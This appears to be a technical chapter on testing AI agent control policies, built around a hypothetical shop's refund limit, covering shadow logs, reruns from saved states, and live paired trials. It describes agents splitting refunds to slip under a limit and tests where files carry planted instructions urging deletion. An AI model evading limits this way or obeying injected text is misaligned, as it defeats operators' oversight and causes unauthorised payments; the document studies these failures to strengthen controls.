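Agents differ widely in how they respond to a missing tool. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. They then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. Depending on the model, the models wrongly went ahead with 23.5% to 73.9% of all tasks, and with 25% to 99% of a group of retail and airline tasks. They might have gone ahead more often without the instruction to check. If the shop withdrew its refund tool, one agent might tell the customer at once that it cannot pay refunds and another might first ask for photographs of the lamp, but the shadow log would contain neither conversation.

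What the agent finds in place of a blocked tool also matters. In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents search a catalogue of 1,665 tools to solve 327 retail tasks. To simulate blocking, the researchers replaced useful tools with similar-looking ones that returned an error, returned a useless value without warning, or did something related but different. At least one route to the answer always remained. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks without blocking, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when the only route left was the longest.

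The silent failures did the most damage, probably because agents had little sign that anything was wrong. This suggests that a shop should not disable its refund tool by making it return an empty answer. The figures do not predict the effect of removing a tool, since the replacements could mislead the agent.

Withdrawing a tool can also disrupt episodes already under way. Ji, who helped build the AI agent Manus, reports in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) that models get confused when earlier steps refer to a tool that is no longer in their context, but gives no figures on how large the problem is. Manus therefore keeps its tool list fixed and prevents the model from choosing certain tools while it writes a call. The agent can see a blocked tool but cannot request it, so there is no refused call to log.

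### Announcing the rule

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of telling an agent about a policy in its prompt. They ran the same 400 shell-command tasks, with the same random seeds, under three conditions: no policy, a stopping policy that the prompt did not mention, and the same policy announced in the prompt. The policy stopped 153 episodes when it was unannounced and 181 when it was announced.

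The researchers also predicted the number of stops from logs collected without the announcement. The prediction was consistent with the unannounced policy but 7.25 percentage points too low for the announced one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points. The announcement led to more stops, although an approver might expect an agent to break a rule less often when it knows the rule. The announcement brought no visible safety benefit, since 10 episodes ended in harm under each of the three conditions.

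The experiment does not show why the agent behaved differently. It may have reacted to the meaning of the announcement, or any extra text in the prompt might have had a similar effect. The prediction failed either way, so the shop can't rely on a log collected without the announcement.

Strictly, a change the agent can see from the first step leaves no agreeing episodes, because the agent never had the new instructions or tool list during logging. For the refund rule, the log-only bounds on the harm rate would widen from 0.5–6.5% to 0–100%. The agent may well behave much as before in most episodes, but the shop would need new runs to find out.

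### Looser rules

Suppose the shop enforces its $100 limit for six months and then considers raising it to $250. The log from those months includes refused payments that the higher limit would have allowed. Supervisors could judge whether each of these payments would have been proper, but they couldn't see how the episode would have continued if the payment had gone through.

The log would also understate how often the agent would request refunds between $100 and $250. After one refusal, the agent may keep its later requests below the limit, and customers who have heard about the limit may ask for less. Some pairs of $90 refunds in the log would have been single requests for $180.

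Running the looser rule in shadow mode does not solve this problem. AWS states that a log-only rule permits nothing, so the agent still receives the refusal, and the episode is now missing what would have followed a payment.

A log collected under loose rules is more useful for judging stricter ones. The shop's original log contains refunds of every size, so the shop can use it to evaluate a stopping policy with a limit of $50, $100 or $250. If the shop had collected its log under a stopping policy with a $100 limit, episodes with larger requests would have ended at those requests, and the shop couldn't tell what would have happened next under a $250 limit.

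The shop should therefore keep its original log after it enforces the $100 rule. A $250 limit is looser than that rule but stricter than no limit, so the original log can still provide bounds on its effects. Those bounds are no wider than the ones for the $100 limit, because every refund above $250 is also above $100. They hold only if the model, the tools and the customers haven't changed since the log was recorded. This isn't a reason to remove safeguards just to collect a fuller log, because any harm done during logging is real.

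### Added tools

The log is even less informative about a new tool, because agents rarely call tools they haven't been offered. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. When the interface restricted the models to a list of tools, they named a nonexistent tool only three times, all by two of the weakest models. When the models wrote their calls as free text, it happened 34 times. If the shop wants to add a store-credit tool, its log will contain few or no attempts to use one, and any it contains are likely to be errors or the result of an attack.

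This can make a shadow run look reassuring. If no active rule permits the store-credit tool, AgentCore leaves it off the agent's list of tools, and a log-only rule that would permit it should not change that. The agent will hardly ever request the tool, so the flip count will stay near zero. Enforcing the rule would block no current traffic, because the rule only adds a permission. But the shop needs to know how the agent would use store credit, which the flip count does not measure.

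A new tool can also affect how the agent uses its existing ones. *AT-AT* (2026), which presents a method for improving tools from records of agents' runs, gives an example from telephone support. A customer had three phone lines, and an agent without a tool for finding a line by its number picked the first one, overlooked that the number did not match, and switched on roaming for it. Agents without the tool stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30 trials. With the tool, the agent identified the right line in all five trials.

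Five trials are not many, since an agent that made the mistake in 7 of 30 trials would still get five in a row right about a quarter of the time. Still, the example shows how a tool that only reads data can affect which account the agent changes. At the shop, a new tool for finding orders by email address could affect which orders the agent refunds.

An agent may also ignore a new tool. *ToolAnchor* (2026) proposes extra training for agents that do not call newly added tools when they should. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) argues that longer tool lists can lead to more wrong choices and premature actions, even when every tool is relevant to the task. So the shop can't assume that adding store credit will change only the episodes where the agent uses it.

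### Shared records and returning customers

A second copy of the agent can run beside the real one with the copy's effects suppressed. The copy receives refusals, but its behaviour becomes a poor guide to how the agent would act live once it reads something that its suppressed actions would have changed.

For example, the copy might request $180, receive a refusal, and then make a $90 refund. If it looks up the order again, the shop's records show no $90 payment, so it may issue the refund a second time. The analyst would count an overpayment that might not have happened if the records had included the first refund. The copy can also appear harmless because of a refund that the new rule would have refused. If the real agent has already paid $180 on the same order, the copy may find that payment and close the case.

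The shop can reduce the problem by giving the copy its own database, in which its changes take effect.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much a wrong starting state can matter, though in a different set-up. One agent worked on a shell-command task for up to seven steps, and a second agent then continued in the same workspace for up to eight. The table shows how often the second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 1,600 planned runs of each kind.

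| How the second agent started | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| From a clean workspace | 17.8% |
| From a saved copy of the workspace the first agent left | About 11.8% |
| In the live relay | 11.5% |

The clean start overstated the harm by 6.3 percentage points because it left out the first agent's changes to the workspace. The saved copy came close to the live result. In other systems a clean start could understate harm, for example if the first agent leaves a mistake that the second makes worse. Both agents in this test were copies of the same model.

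Separate harm rates for two agents also don't show how often both cause harm in the same case. The first agent broke the rules in 16.9% of relays and the second in 11.5%. If these violations were independent, both agents would have broken the rules in about 2% of relays, but both did so in 8.5%, probably because some tasks were risky for both. Assuming independence would also overestimate the share of relays with at least one violation, at about 26% instead of the actual 20%. If the shop had one agent for refunds and another for store credit, it could make the same mistake when combining their separate logs.

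Effects can also carry over from one episode to the next. Under the new rule, a customer might receive $90 today and another $90 on the same order in a new chat tomorrow. The shop's definition of harm covers payments within one episode, so neither chat would count as harmful. The shop should add up unauthorised payments per order across episodes, and it can use the existing log to check how often this already happens. If the agent keeps notes between chats, a refusal in one could also change how it handles the next.

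Customers have no reason to adapt to a rule in shadow mode, because it never blocks their requests. Once the shop enforces the rule, they may take weeks to discover that several small requests succeed where a large one fails. The harm rate could therefore be low for the first few days and rise later.

### Changing the model at the same time

If the shop updates its model when it switches on the rule, the old log no longer provides direct evidence about any episode. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, which rules out a fault in the replay. At 95% confidence, the new model would reproduce at most 3.7% of such episodes.

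Exact reproduction is a demanding test. Even the original model reproduced only two of the 99 episodes after a change to its low-level computing routines, and one after a change in numerical precision. The result for the new model means that the shop cannot use the 50 harmful episodes among its 9,400 agreeing ones as evidence about that model. It does not show that the new model is more or less harmful, because a different sequence of steps may still lead to the same outcome.

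The shop can avoid this by updating the model first, collecting a fresh shadow log with it, and then enforcing the refund rule. If both changes must happen together, the shop needs to run the new model from the first step with the rule enforced.

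## Replaying single requests and rerunning from saved states

The shop does not know how 600 of its 10,000 logged episodes would end after a refusal, but it can learn a lot in a test environment before it refuses any real customer. In a fixed-request replay, it submits one recorded tool call unchanged to the old and new policies and compares what the service does. In a rerun from a saved state, it restores an episode to the moment of the flagged call, refuses the call, and lets the agent continue.

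### Fixed-request replay

Hagverdiyev used fixed-request replay to test how five small models handled tasks with malicious instructions. One run went like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as summarising a file, and requests the file.
2. The file contains a planted instruction, for example to delete it. The model writes its next request once, and the test software freezes the action, the target and the arguments.
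3. The software resets the service and repeats the earlier steps, so that every policy starts from the same state.
4. It submits the frozen request under each policy and records whether the service carried it out and what changed.
5. If a policy refuses the request, the model receives the refusal and makes one more decision, which Hagverdiyev analyses separately.

The software freezes the request because the model's output is partly random, so one policy might otherwise receive a deletion and another a harmless read. It resets the service between policies because a deletion under one would otherwise leave nothing to delete under the next, and the request would fail even if the policy allowed it.

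The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, email and payments, and each model went through every scenario ten times. With broad credentials, the service carried out a harmful request after 8.9% of the most resistant model's decisions and 37.8% of the least resistant model's. It carried out none under the three policies that limited the model to the actions and resources its task required. Hagverdiyev points out that any correctly enforced limit of this kind should produce that zero. The three policies also refused none of the 2,463 permitted tool requests the models made after reading the malicious text, and an approver may learn more from this result.

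The refund shop would use replay mainly to test its enforcement software. The log already contains the new policy's verdicts, but a logged verdict of "refuse" does not prove that the software would block the payment, as Wu's team found when their switch was not connected. The shop can submit its flagged calls to the payment provider's test environment with the rule enforced and check that no money moves. It can add requests with known correct verdicts, such as a refund of exactly $100, a $180 refund with a valid code, and the same $180 refund with a space after the code. These replays need no new model calls, so they cost little to run.

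### Why the replay stops at the refusal

A model that has read a refusal has a different context from one that has read a payment confirmation, so the two have no shared next request to compare. One of Hagverdiyev's traces also shows how much the next request depends on chance. The model was supposed to list a calendar called "project" but requested "project-1", which did not exist, and all three restrictive policies refused. The model repeated the request after one refusal and asked for the right calendar after the other two. Hagverdiyev therefore leaves recovery out of the paired estimate. The method shows whether the service would have carried out the same call, but not how the episode would have ended.

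The separate figures on recovery are easy to misread because they cover only the model's next decision after a refusal. That decision counts as a "safe continuation" if the model makes a permitted call that succeeds or calls no tool. The share of safe continuations ranged from 53.9% for one model to 100% for another, and no model caused harm with its next step. A refund agent that closed the chat on a customer with a fair claim would pass. An agent that paid the first $90 of a split refund would also pass, because the test would end before it could make another payment.

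### Rerunning an episode from a saved state

To see the rest of the episode, the shop has to run the agent again. Zhao and colleagues did this as follows:

1. While collecting the log, save a copy of the agent's working environment before each call that a new policy might block.
2. Apply the new policy to the log and find the first deviation in each episode.
3. Restore the copy from just before that call, and rebuild the agent's context from the logged messages.
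4. Refuse the call, as the new policy would.
5. Let the agent continue to the end with the new policy switched on and with whatever steps it had left.
6. Add the harmful reruns to the harmful episodes that the log already settles.

They applied this method to the two refuse-and-continue policies in their 7,200-episode test. For the strict policy, the log contained 387 harmful episodes with no block and 23 in which the block came at the last step, after the harm. Of the episodes in which the agent could continue after the refusal, 730 were harmful. The total of 1,140 gives an estimated harm rate of 15.8%, compared with 16.5% in the live runs. For the lenient policy, the estimate was 27.9% and the live rate was 28.8%. The reruns led to the same decision on each policy as the live runs. The researchers had fixed the estimates before reading the live records.

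Both estimates were slightly low, as were those in two other comparisons. Across the four, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than estimated. These gaps were within the margins the researchers had set, but for the strict and lenient policies they were larger than chance would easily explain. An estimate just below the ceiling should therefore not be treated as a pass.

The reruns for both policies took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, about 15% of the number needed to test both policies live on all 7,200 tasks. This comparison overstates the savings, because a smaller live test would have been enough. The researchers calculated that a live test with a 90% chance of reaching both correct decisions would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. The 15% also excludes the 102,779 calls used to collect the log. With those included, the reruns took about twice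 as many calls as the smaller live test would have. A shop that has just finished a shadow run already has its log, and it can do the reruns without refusing any customers.

### Which states to save

The shop has to save states during the shadow run, before it knows which ones it will need. If the limit is certain to be $100, the software can save the state just before the first refund request above $100 in each episode. If managers might choose a higher limit later, the software needs to save more states, but not one for every large request.

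Zhao and colleagues prove that, for policies that block every call above some threshold, the software needs a copy only before a call that scores higher than all earlier calls in the episode. For example, an agent might request refunds of $120, $110 and $300. Any limit that blocks the $110 request would already have blocked the $120 one, so the shop needs copies only before the $120 and $300 requests. The software can also skip calls at the last step and calls after which the outcome is already certain. In their test, they saved a copy before every call that scored above a low threshold, producing 16,456 copies and 441 gigabytes of data. They later calculated that 6,332 copies and 173 gigabytes would have been enough to estimate harm.

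A team can also rebuild a state from the log. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that returns the recorded model responses and tool results up to a chosen point and restores the files to their recorded version. It does this without calling the model or the tools again, so no payment or email goes out a second time. After the chosen point, everything runs live.

The tools also have to run live after the refusal, because the recorded results come from an episode in which the payment succeeded. *Chronicle* (2026), which also mixes recorded and live steps, stops with an error if the agent calls a recorded component more or fewer times than in the log, for example by retrying. It does not detect the same number of calls made in a different order, so an agent could receive a recorded result that does not fit its request.

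In one of Zhao and colleagues' smaller tests, which resembles the shop's case, an agent changed airline bookings. The researchers rebuilt the booking database without saved copies by repeating the changes in the log. The estimated harm rate was 49.75%, and the live rate was 49.83%. The shop could rebuild its order records the same way if it logged every change to them.

### Rerunning the refund episodes

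The shop draws 200 of its 600 open episodes at random and reruns each once with the refund rule enforced. In 20 of them, the agent pays more than $100 on an order without a valid code. If 10% of all open episodes would end this way, the formula for the harm rate gives

harm = 0.5% + 6% × 10% = 1.1%.

The rule would therefore cut harm from 2.0% of episodes to about 1.1%.

With only 200 reruns, the true share of harmful endings could plausibly be from 6% to 15%, which puts the harm rate between roughly 0.9% and 1.4%. This range accounts only for sampling error in the reruns. If the shop also allows for sampling error in the log, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most about 1.65%. That is below the 2% ceiling, but the shop still has to consider whether the reruns were realistic. It must also count the successful reruns and do the same calculation for task success.

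The engineers have to draw the episodes at random. If they picked the ones that were easiest to restore, they would probably choose short and simple ones, and the measured harm rate might be too low. Failed restorations cause a similar problem. The shop's decision rule counts an episode with an unknown outcome as harmful, and it allows about 29 harmful endings in 200 reruns. If the shop could not restore ten of the episodes it drew, and 20 others ended in harm, the total would be 30, and the shop would have to rerun more episodes before it could approve the permission rule.

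### How restoration error limits the result

More reruns make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct errors caused by differences between restored and live episodes. Zhao and colleagues define restoration error as the most that any outcome's probability differs between a restored run and a live one. They prove that this can shift the estimated harm rate by at most the restoration error times the share of open episodes.

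For the shop, an error of 10 percentage points could shift the harm rate by up to 0.6 points (10% × 6%). Under the researchers' strict policy, which left about 35% of episodes open, the same error could shift it by 3.5 points. Reruns are therefore most reliable when the log determines the outcome of most episodes.

The shop's estimate of 1.1% is 0.9 points below its ceiling. A restoration error of 15 percentage points could account for that entire gap, and then the shop couldn't justify approval however many reruns it did. Sampling error also takes up part of the gap, so with 200 reruns the shop can tolerate a restoration error of only about five points.

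The log doesn't show how large this error is. Zhao and colleagues compared the files in each restored environment with those in the original, and all 3,961 reruns for their two policies passed. But they checked only files, and an earlier version of their method had failed all ten checks on states restored partway through an episode.

The shop can also run its own check by restoring some flagged episodes and letting the payment go through, as it did in the shadow run. A quarter of the flagged episodes ended in harm then, so about a quarter of these reruns should too. A clearly different share would reveal a fault in the restoration. If the shares match, that is weaker evidence that the restoration works, because errors in different episodes can cancel out and the test environment might handle payments correctly but not refusals.

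### What a saved state leaves out

Copying the files may not be enough to restore an environment in which programs are running. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, explains that a program still running after a restore may still hold in memory file contents that no longer exist on the disk. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds an environment from its files only between actions, and only if no later action depends on a background program, an open connection or an interactive session from an earlier one. A refund agent that sends separate requests to its tools probably meets the second condition, but a coding agent that has started a test server does not.

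**Outside services.** Restoring a saved copy resets local files and programs but doesn't undo effects elsewhere, as *Planarian* (2026) notes in a comparison of such systems. In the lamp episode, the $180 that the shop really paid could mislead a rerun agent, just as it could mislead a second copy running beside the real agent. The shop therefore needs a test account that shows the customer's refunds as they stood before the call.

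By the time of the rerun, the deadline for returning the lamp may have passed or the product may be out of stock. The shop can set the test system's clock back, but it can't do this for a courier's tracking page.

Sometimes the log does not show which state to restore. After a tool call times out, the action may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without yet appearing in the records. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) takes one decision by a model and works out its result in each of these three situations. A retry without protection against duplicates creates a second effect in two of them. If an $80 refund timed out before the agent requested another $150, the shop should rerun that episode both with and without the $80 payment. If the two endings differ, it should count the less favourable one.

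### Simulated customers, supervisors and tools

The real customer received a payment in the shadow run and cannot now react to a refusal, so the rerun needs a stand-in. Researchers usually use another language model, but two studies that compared such simulations with real people found substantial errors.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones on customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, so the shop can't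 correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

If the share of harmful endings among the open episodes were also wrong by nine points, the shop's estimated harm rate would shift by about half a percentage point, which is more than the five-point error it can tolerate. The shop could rerun the same episodes with two different models as the customer and compare the results. It could also have staff play the customer in some of them. Staff would be more realistic in some ways, but they have no money at stake and may give up sooner than a determined fraudster.

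The shop has better data for simulating the supervisors, because they have already reviewed every order on which the agent paid more than $100. The test software can issue a code wherever they said they would have issued one. This reproduces their judgement but not the wait for an answer, during which a real customer might leave. If the provider rejected the original payment, there is no review to use, so a supervisor has to decide the case.

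Simulated tools introduce their own errors. If a language model generates the tools' replies, it may accept an invalid code or leave out a refund it confirmed two steps earlier. The shop has real software for orders and payments, so it is better off running a test copy of that software.

### Benchmarks that branch from one point

Several research groups now compare alternative continuations of the same episode. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao et al., 2026) used such branches to train a controller that helps an agent decide when to act and when to ask. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) is a benchmark of long conversations in which a user or a document pushes an agent to break a policy. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi et al., 2026) compared matched versions of the same task, but ran each from the beginning.

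| Benchmark | What the branches share | What differs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Agents' Last Doubt* | A saved state at each of 1,036 decision points | The kind of action the agent must take for one turn | The agent finishes the episode without restrictions |
| Asif and colleagues, *BLINDSPOT* | The conversation and saved state up to a risky step | An intervention, such as a block or a request for approval | A new run, a check against the rules, or an estimate |
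| Yang and colleagues, *AGENTBOUNDARY* | The tools and the general course of the task | How risky the task looks, and whether it is permitted | A complete run from the first step |

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, the restriction lasts one turn, and the researchers acknowledge that their data do not capture the effect of repeated interventions. A refund test designed this way would refuse the $180 request and then allow whatever came next, including a second request for $180, so the shop has to keep its rule on for the rest of the episode.

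They also ran each action only once per decision point, for a total of 3,115 outcomes. A single run is a poor guide to which action is better. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and each is tried once, the worse action will come out ahead in 20% of cases and the two will tie in half. For the same reason, the shop can estimate an average from its 200 reruns, but one rerun of the lamp episode can't show what the agent would usually do with that customer.

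*BLINDSPOT* labels each branch as executed, validated or estimated, and reports the three kinds separately. An executed branch is a new run from the saved state. A validated branch relies on a check of the rules or records. Such a check could confirm that the $180 payment did not go out, but it could not show whether the agent then split it. Only executed branches would help the shop with its open episodes.

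The benchmark also shows why a rerun should continue to the end of the episode. In 16 conversations where an agent eventually did something unsafe, none of the failures came in the first four turns, and it took until turn 11 for half of them to occur. These conversations were deliberate attacks on the agent, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer late failures.

*AGENTBOUNDARY* cannot estimate what would follow a refusal in a logged episode, because its runs do not continue from logged episodes. It is more useful for finding cases that a log may lack. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions in tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. A language model simulated the tools, so the exact figures may not carry over to real software. The shop could write similar pairs of cases for its own agent and run both with the new rule enforced.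 For example, one case could have an angry customer with a valid code, and the other a polite customer with an invented code.

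## When a live paired comparison is needed, and how to run one

Reruns from saved states rely on simulated customers and copied records, and either can make the results misleading. In a live paired comparison, the shop runs the agent from the start of each task with the old and the new policy enforced, and compares the outcomes pair by pair. "Live" means that the policies are enforced, so the tasks can run either in test copies with simulated customers or in the shop with real customers, who could be harmed.

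### A procedure for deciding

A live comparison takes more work than reading a log, so an organisation should first check whether it can decide without one. Steps 2 to 5 below follow Zhao and colleagues' framework.

1. Check whether the agent or its users can notice the change before the first decision flip, whether the change adds a tool, and whether other agents alter the same records. If any of these applies, the old log is a poor guide, so go to step 6.
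2. Count the episodes with a decision flip. If there are so few that even the upper limit on their share could not affect the decision, decide from the log.
3. If the new policy is a stopping policy and the log records when each harm occurred, read the result from the log.
4. If the agent continues after a refusal, calculate the log-only bounds. If they meet or fail the decision rule as a whole, even after allowing for sampling error, decide.
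5. If the bounds leave the decision open, rerun a random sample of the open episodes from saved states. Decide if the result clears the limits by more than the sampling and restoration errors.
6. Otherwise, run both policies with enforcement on. Begin in isolated test copies, and involve real customers only for what the copies cannot show.

A shop with a harm ceiling of 7% could settle the harm question at step 4, because the log alone shows that the refund rule's harm rate is below 6.9%. With a ceiling of 2%, the shop must go on to step 5, where its 200 reruns suggested a rate of about 1.1%. If it doubts its simulated customers and supervisors, more reruns of the same kind won't help, and it needs a trial with real people.

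### What the two runs in a pair can share

The shop normally can't serve the same real request twice. Once the agent has paid a customer $180 for a broken lamp, the shop can't return that customer to the start of the chat and refuse the payment instead. It therefore has to pair something other than two runs of the same request, or compare groups without pairing.

| Comparison | How it would work for the refund rule | Main weakness |
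|---|---|---|
| The same task in two isolated copies | Each copy has its own order records, payment test account and simulated customer, and enforces one of the policies | The customers and supervisors are not real |
| Matched tasks | The shop finds two customers with similar orders and complaints, and a coin toss decides who gets the new policy | The two customers still differ in ways the shop cannot see |
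| Alternating periods | The whole shop uses one policy for a day, and a coin toss decides the policy for the next day | Effects carry over from one day to the next, and there are few days |
| Randomised groups, unpaired | A coin toss assigns each customer to one policy for the whole trial | The shop needs more episodes, and the groups may affect each other |

The two copies need separate records and should start from the same state, as in the security tests by Sankar and colleagues.

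In a trial with real customers, the shop should assign policies by customer, not by episode. If it assigned a policy at random for each chat, a customer who received a refusal in the morning could open a new chat in the afternoon and get the payment under the old policy. The shop would then count that harmful episode against the old policy, although the new policy had caused it.

In statistics, interference means that one subject's treatment affects another's outcome. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing method on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers change their behaviour, which affects the other drivers' earnings, so comparing the two groups does not show what would happen if every driver had the new prices.

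The supervisors' workload creates a similar problem. If the shop handles 100,000 episodes a month, the new rule could produce about 200 requests for codes a day. In a trial with a tenth of the customers, supervisors would receive only about 20 a day and might answer each within a minute. After the full launch, customers might wait much longer, and more of them would leave. The trial would then have overstated the success rate, even with correct randomisation.

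**Alternating periods.** A switchback experiment deals with this by giving everyone the same policy at any one time and alternating between the old and new policies. For the refund rule, the supervisors would face the full number of requests on every day with the new policy. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites an early example, a 1941 study that alternated the diets of individual dairy cows to measure the effect on their milk.

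However, one period can affect the next. Requests for codes may still be waiting when the shop switches back, and customers who were refused on Monday may return on Tuesday. Frequent switching balances the two policies over time, but as *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains, each policy also has to stay in place long enough for the previous one's effects to fade.

One remedy is to drop the data from the first hours after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* analyses how much this helps when old effects fade at a steady rate. If all the data is kept, the error cannot shrink faster than the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it takes an experiment at least eight times as long. If the early data is dropped, roughly four times the length is enough, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. But the result then describes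 only the later part of each period, and a shop that dropped the first hours might lose the data from when customers were most confused.

Switchbacks also yield less information than their number of episodes suggests. A four-week trial with a new coin toss every day could include more than 90,000 episodes but only 28 random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that the number of observations alone does not show how likely an experiment is to detect an effect. Shorter periods would give the refund shop more assignments, but more of its data would come from the hours just after a switch.

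A switchback would not suit effects that take weeks to appear or that never fade. Customers who have learnt to ask for two payments of $90 will still know to do so after the shop switches back. To study such effects, the shop would need to keep some customers on the new policy for a long time, or introduce it in some countries before others.

### Why test copies and real customers can give different answers

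*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that when users adapt, comparing two systems on the same requests measures something different from comparing them in a live trial. With the same requests, the difference comes from the systems alone, whereas in a live trial each system also influences what its users request next.

In Li's example, two models each draft emails for 100 users. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft try something difficult next. On their second request, 80 of the better model's users bring a difficult task, compared with 10 of the other's. Over both rounds, the better model has a success rate of 81%, compared with 87% for the other, even though it is at least as good at both kinds of task.

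Something similar could happen at the refund shop, in the opposite direction. If customers with large claims learn that the agent often refuses them, they may phone instead. The remaining chats would be easier, so the agent's success rate would rise without any customer getting better service. Li recommends reporting how the mix of requests changes as well as the results for each kind. For the shop, that means counting refund requests by size in both groups and tracking those made by phone.

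Li also derives a condition under which the two methods must agree on which system is better. The difference on the same requests must be large compared with how far the mix of requests could shift and how much the new system's results vary between kinds of request. The shop can make a rough check of this sort. If 10% of episodes with a flagged request end in harm under the new rule, against about 0.5% of the others, the overall harm rate would return to 2% only if the share of flagged episodes rose from 6% to about 15%, which the shop may consider unlikely. The check does not cover customers who begin to split their requests, because that would raise the harm rate among unflagged episodes.

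### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the shop runs 102 tasks with a flagged refund call, each once under either policy in isolated copies, and gets these results:

| | New policy: harm | New policy: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy: harm | 2 | 23 |
| Old policy: no harm | 8 | 69 |

Only the 31 discordant pairs, in which one run ended in harm and the other did not, are evidence of which policy is safer. In the other 71 pairs, both runs ended the same way. If the policies were equally safe, each discordant pair would be as likely to favor one policy as the other, like a coin toss. The shop can therefore calculate how often 31 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 23 to 8.

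This is McNemar's test, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes for comparing two agents on the same tasks. With *b* and *c* as the two discordant counts, the usual statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (23 − 8)² / 31 ≈ 7.3.

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time if the policies were equally safe.

Software packages offer several versions of the test, and the one labelled "exact" is not the best choice. For the shop's table, it gives 1.1% instead of 0.7%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version and the continuity-corrected version detect real differences considerably less often than the uncorrected version or the mid-*p* version. Mid-*p* also gives 0.7% for the shop's table.

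The shop also needs to know the size of the effect. Harm fell from 25 of 102 runs to 10, a drop of about 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. Flagged episodes make up 6% of all episodes, so the overall harm rate would fall by about 0.9 points, and plausibly by anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

The eight tasks in which only the new policy led to harm need a closer look. Some may be due to chance, but if the agent split a refund in most of them, the shop has found a fault it can fix. Reporting only the net improvement of 15 tasks would hide these eight, just as a net figure would have hidden the newly created attacks in Ray's paired reruns.

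### How many episodes the refund trial needs

The shop wants to detect a fall in harm from 2.0% to 1.1% of episodes. It uses the common standards of a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large if it is real.

A comparison between two randomised groups needs about 2,950 episodes in each. Harm is rare, so these groups would contain only about 59 and 32 harmful episodes.

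For a paired design, the number depends on how often the runs in a pair disagree. The shop can estimate this from its earlier results, in which 25% of flagged episodes ended in harm under the old policy and about 10% of the reruns did under the new one. If the two outcomes in a flagged pair are independent, then

- only the old policy leads to harm in 25% × 90% = 22.5% of flagged pairs
- only the new policy leads to harm in 10% × 75% = 7.5% of flagged pairs.

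The share of discordant pairs, *d*, is therefore 30%, and the difference, *δ*, is 15%. The number of pairs needed is

*n* = (1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*² ≈ 102.

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan comparisons of two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

If the shop pairs tasks of every kind, only 6% of the pairs are flagged. Assuming the unflagged pairs show no differences, *d* falls to 1.8% and *δ* to 0.9%, and the formula gives about 1,740 pairs. About 104 of these would be flagged, so the other 1,640 add almost nothing.

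| Design | Size needed | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised groups, all episodes compared | About 2,950 episodes per group | 5,900 |
| Pairs of all tasks | About 1,740 pairs | 3,480 |
| Pairs of tasks with a flagged call | About 100 pairs | 200 |
| Randomised groups, only flagged episodes compared | About 1,650 episodes per group, of which 100 are flagged | 3,300 |

The last design is often the most practical with real customers. The shop keeps the new rule in shadow mode for the old-policy group, so that it can mark flagged episodes in both groups, and then compares only the flagged episodes. This is fair because the agent and the customer experience the same thing under either policy until the first flagged call, so the group cannot affect whether an episode contains one. This assumes that nobody can notice the new rule before then and that earlier episodes don't influence later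 ones. Selecting episodes by something that happens after the first flagged call, such as a second refusal, would make the comparison unfair.

The figure of 1,740 pairs depends on unflagged tasks always ending the same way in both runs. But about 0.5% of unflagged episodes ended in harm during the shadow run, and the agent may cause harm in one run of such a task but not in the next. If these outcomes were independent between runs, the shop would need about 2,700 pairs, and the paired comparison would lose most of its advantage over randomised groups.

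The figure of 100 pairs holds only if every task with a flagged call in the log produces one again. The agent might instead ask for a photograph or offer a replacement lamp. If a fifth of the chosen tasks produced no flagged call and ended the same way under both policies, the shop would need about 130 pairs. Restricting the trial to these tasks also leaves out any that had no flagged call in the log but would have one in another run.

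These sample sizes are for detecting a difference between the policies, but the shop's decision rule requires it to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 2%. If the true rate is 1.1%, a live test of 1,000 new-policy episodes would have about a 69% chance of meeting this requirement, and about 1,300 episodes would raise the chance to 80%. This test doesn't strictly need a comparison group, but having one would show whether fraud was unusually low or high in the month of the trial.

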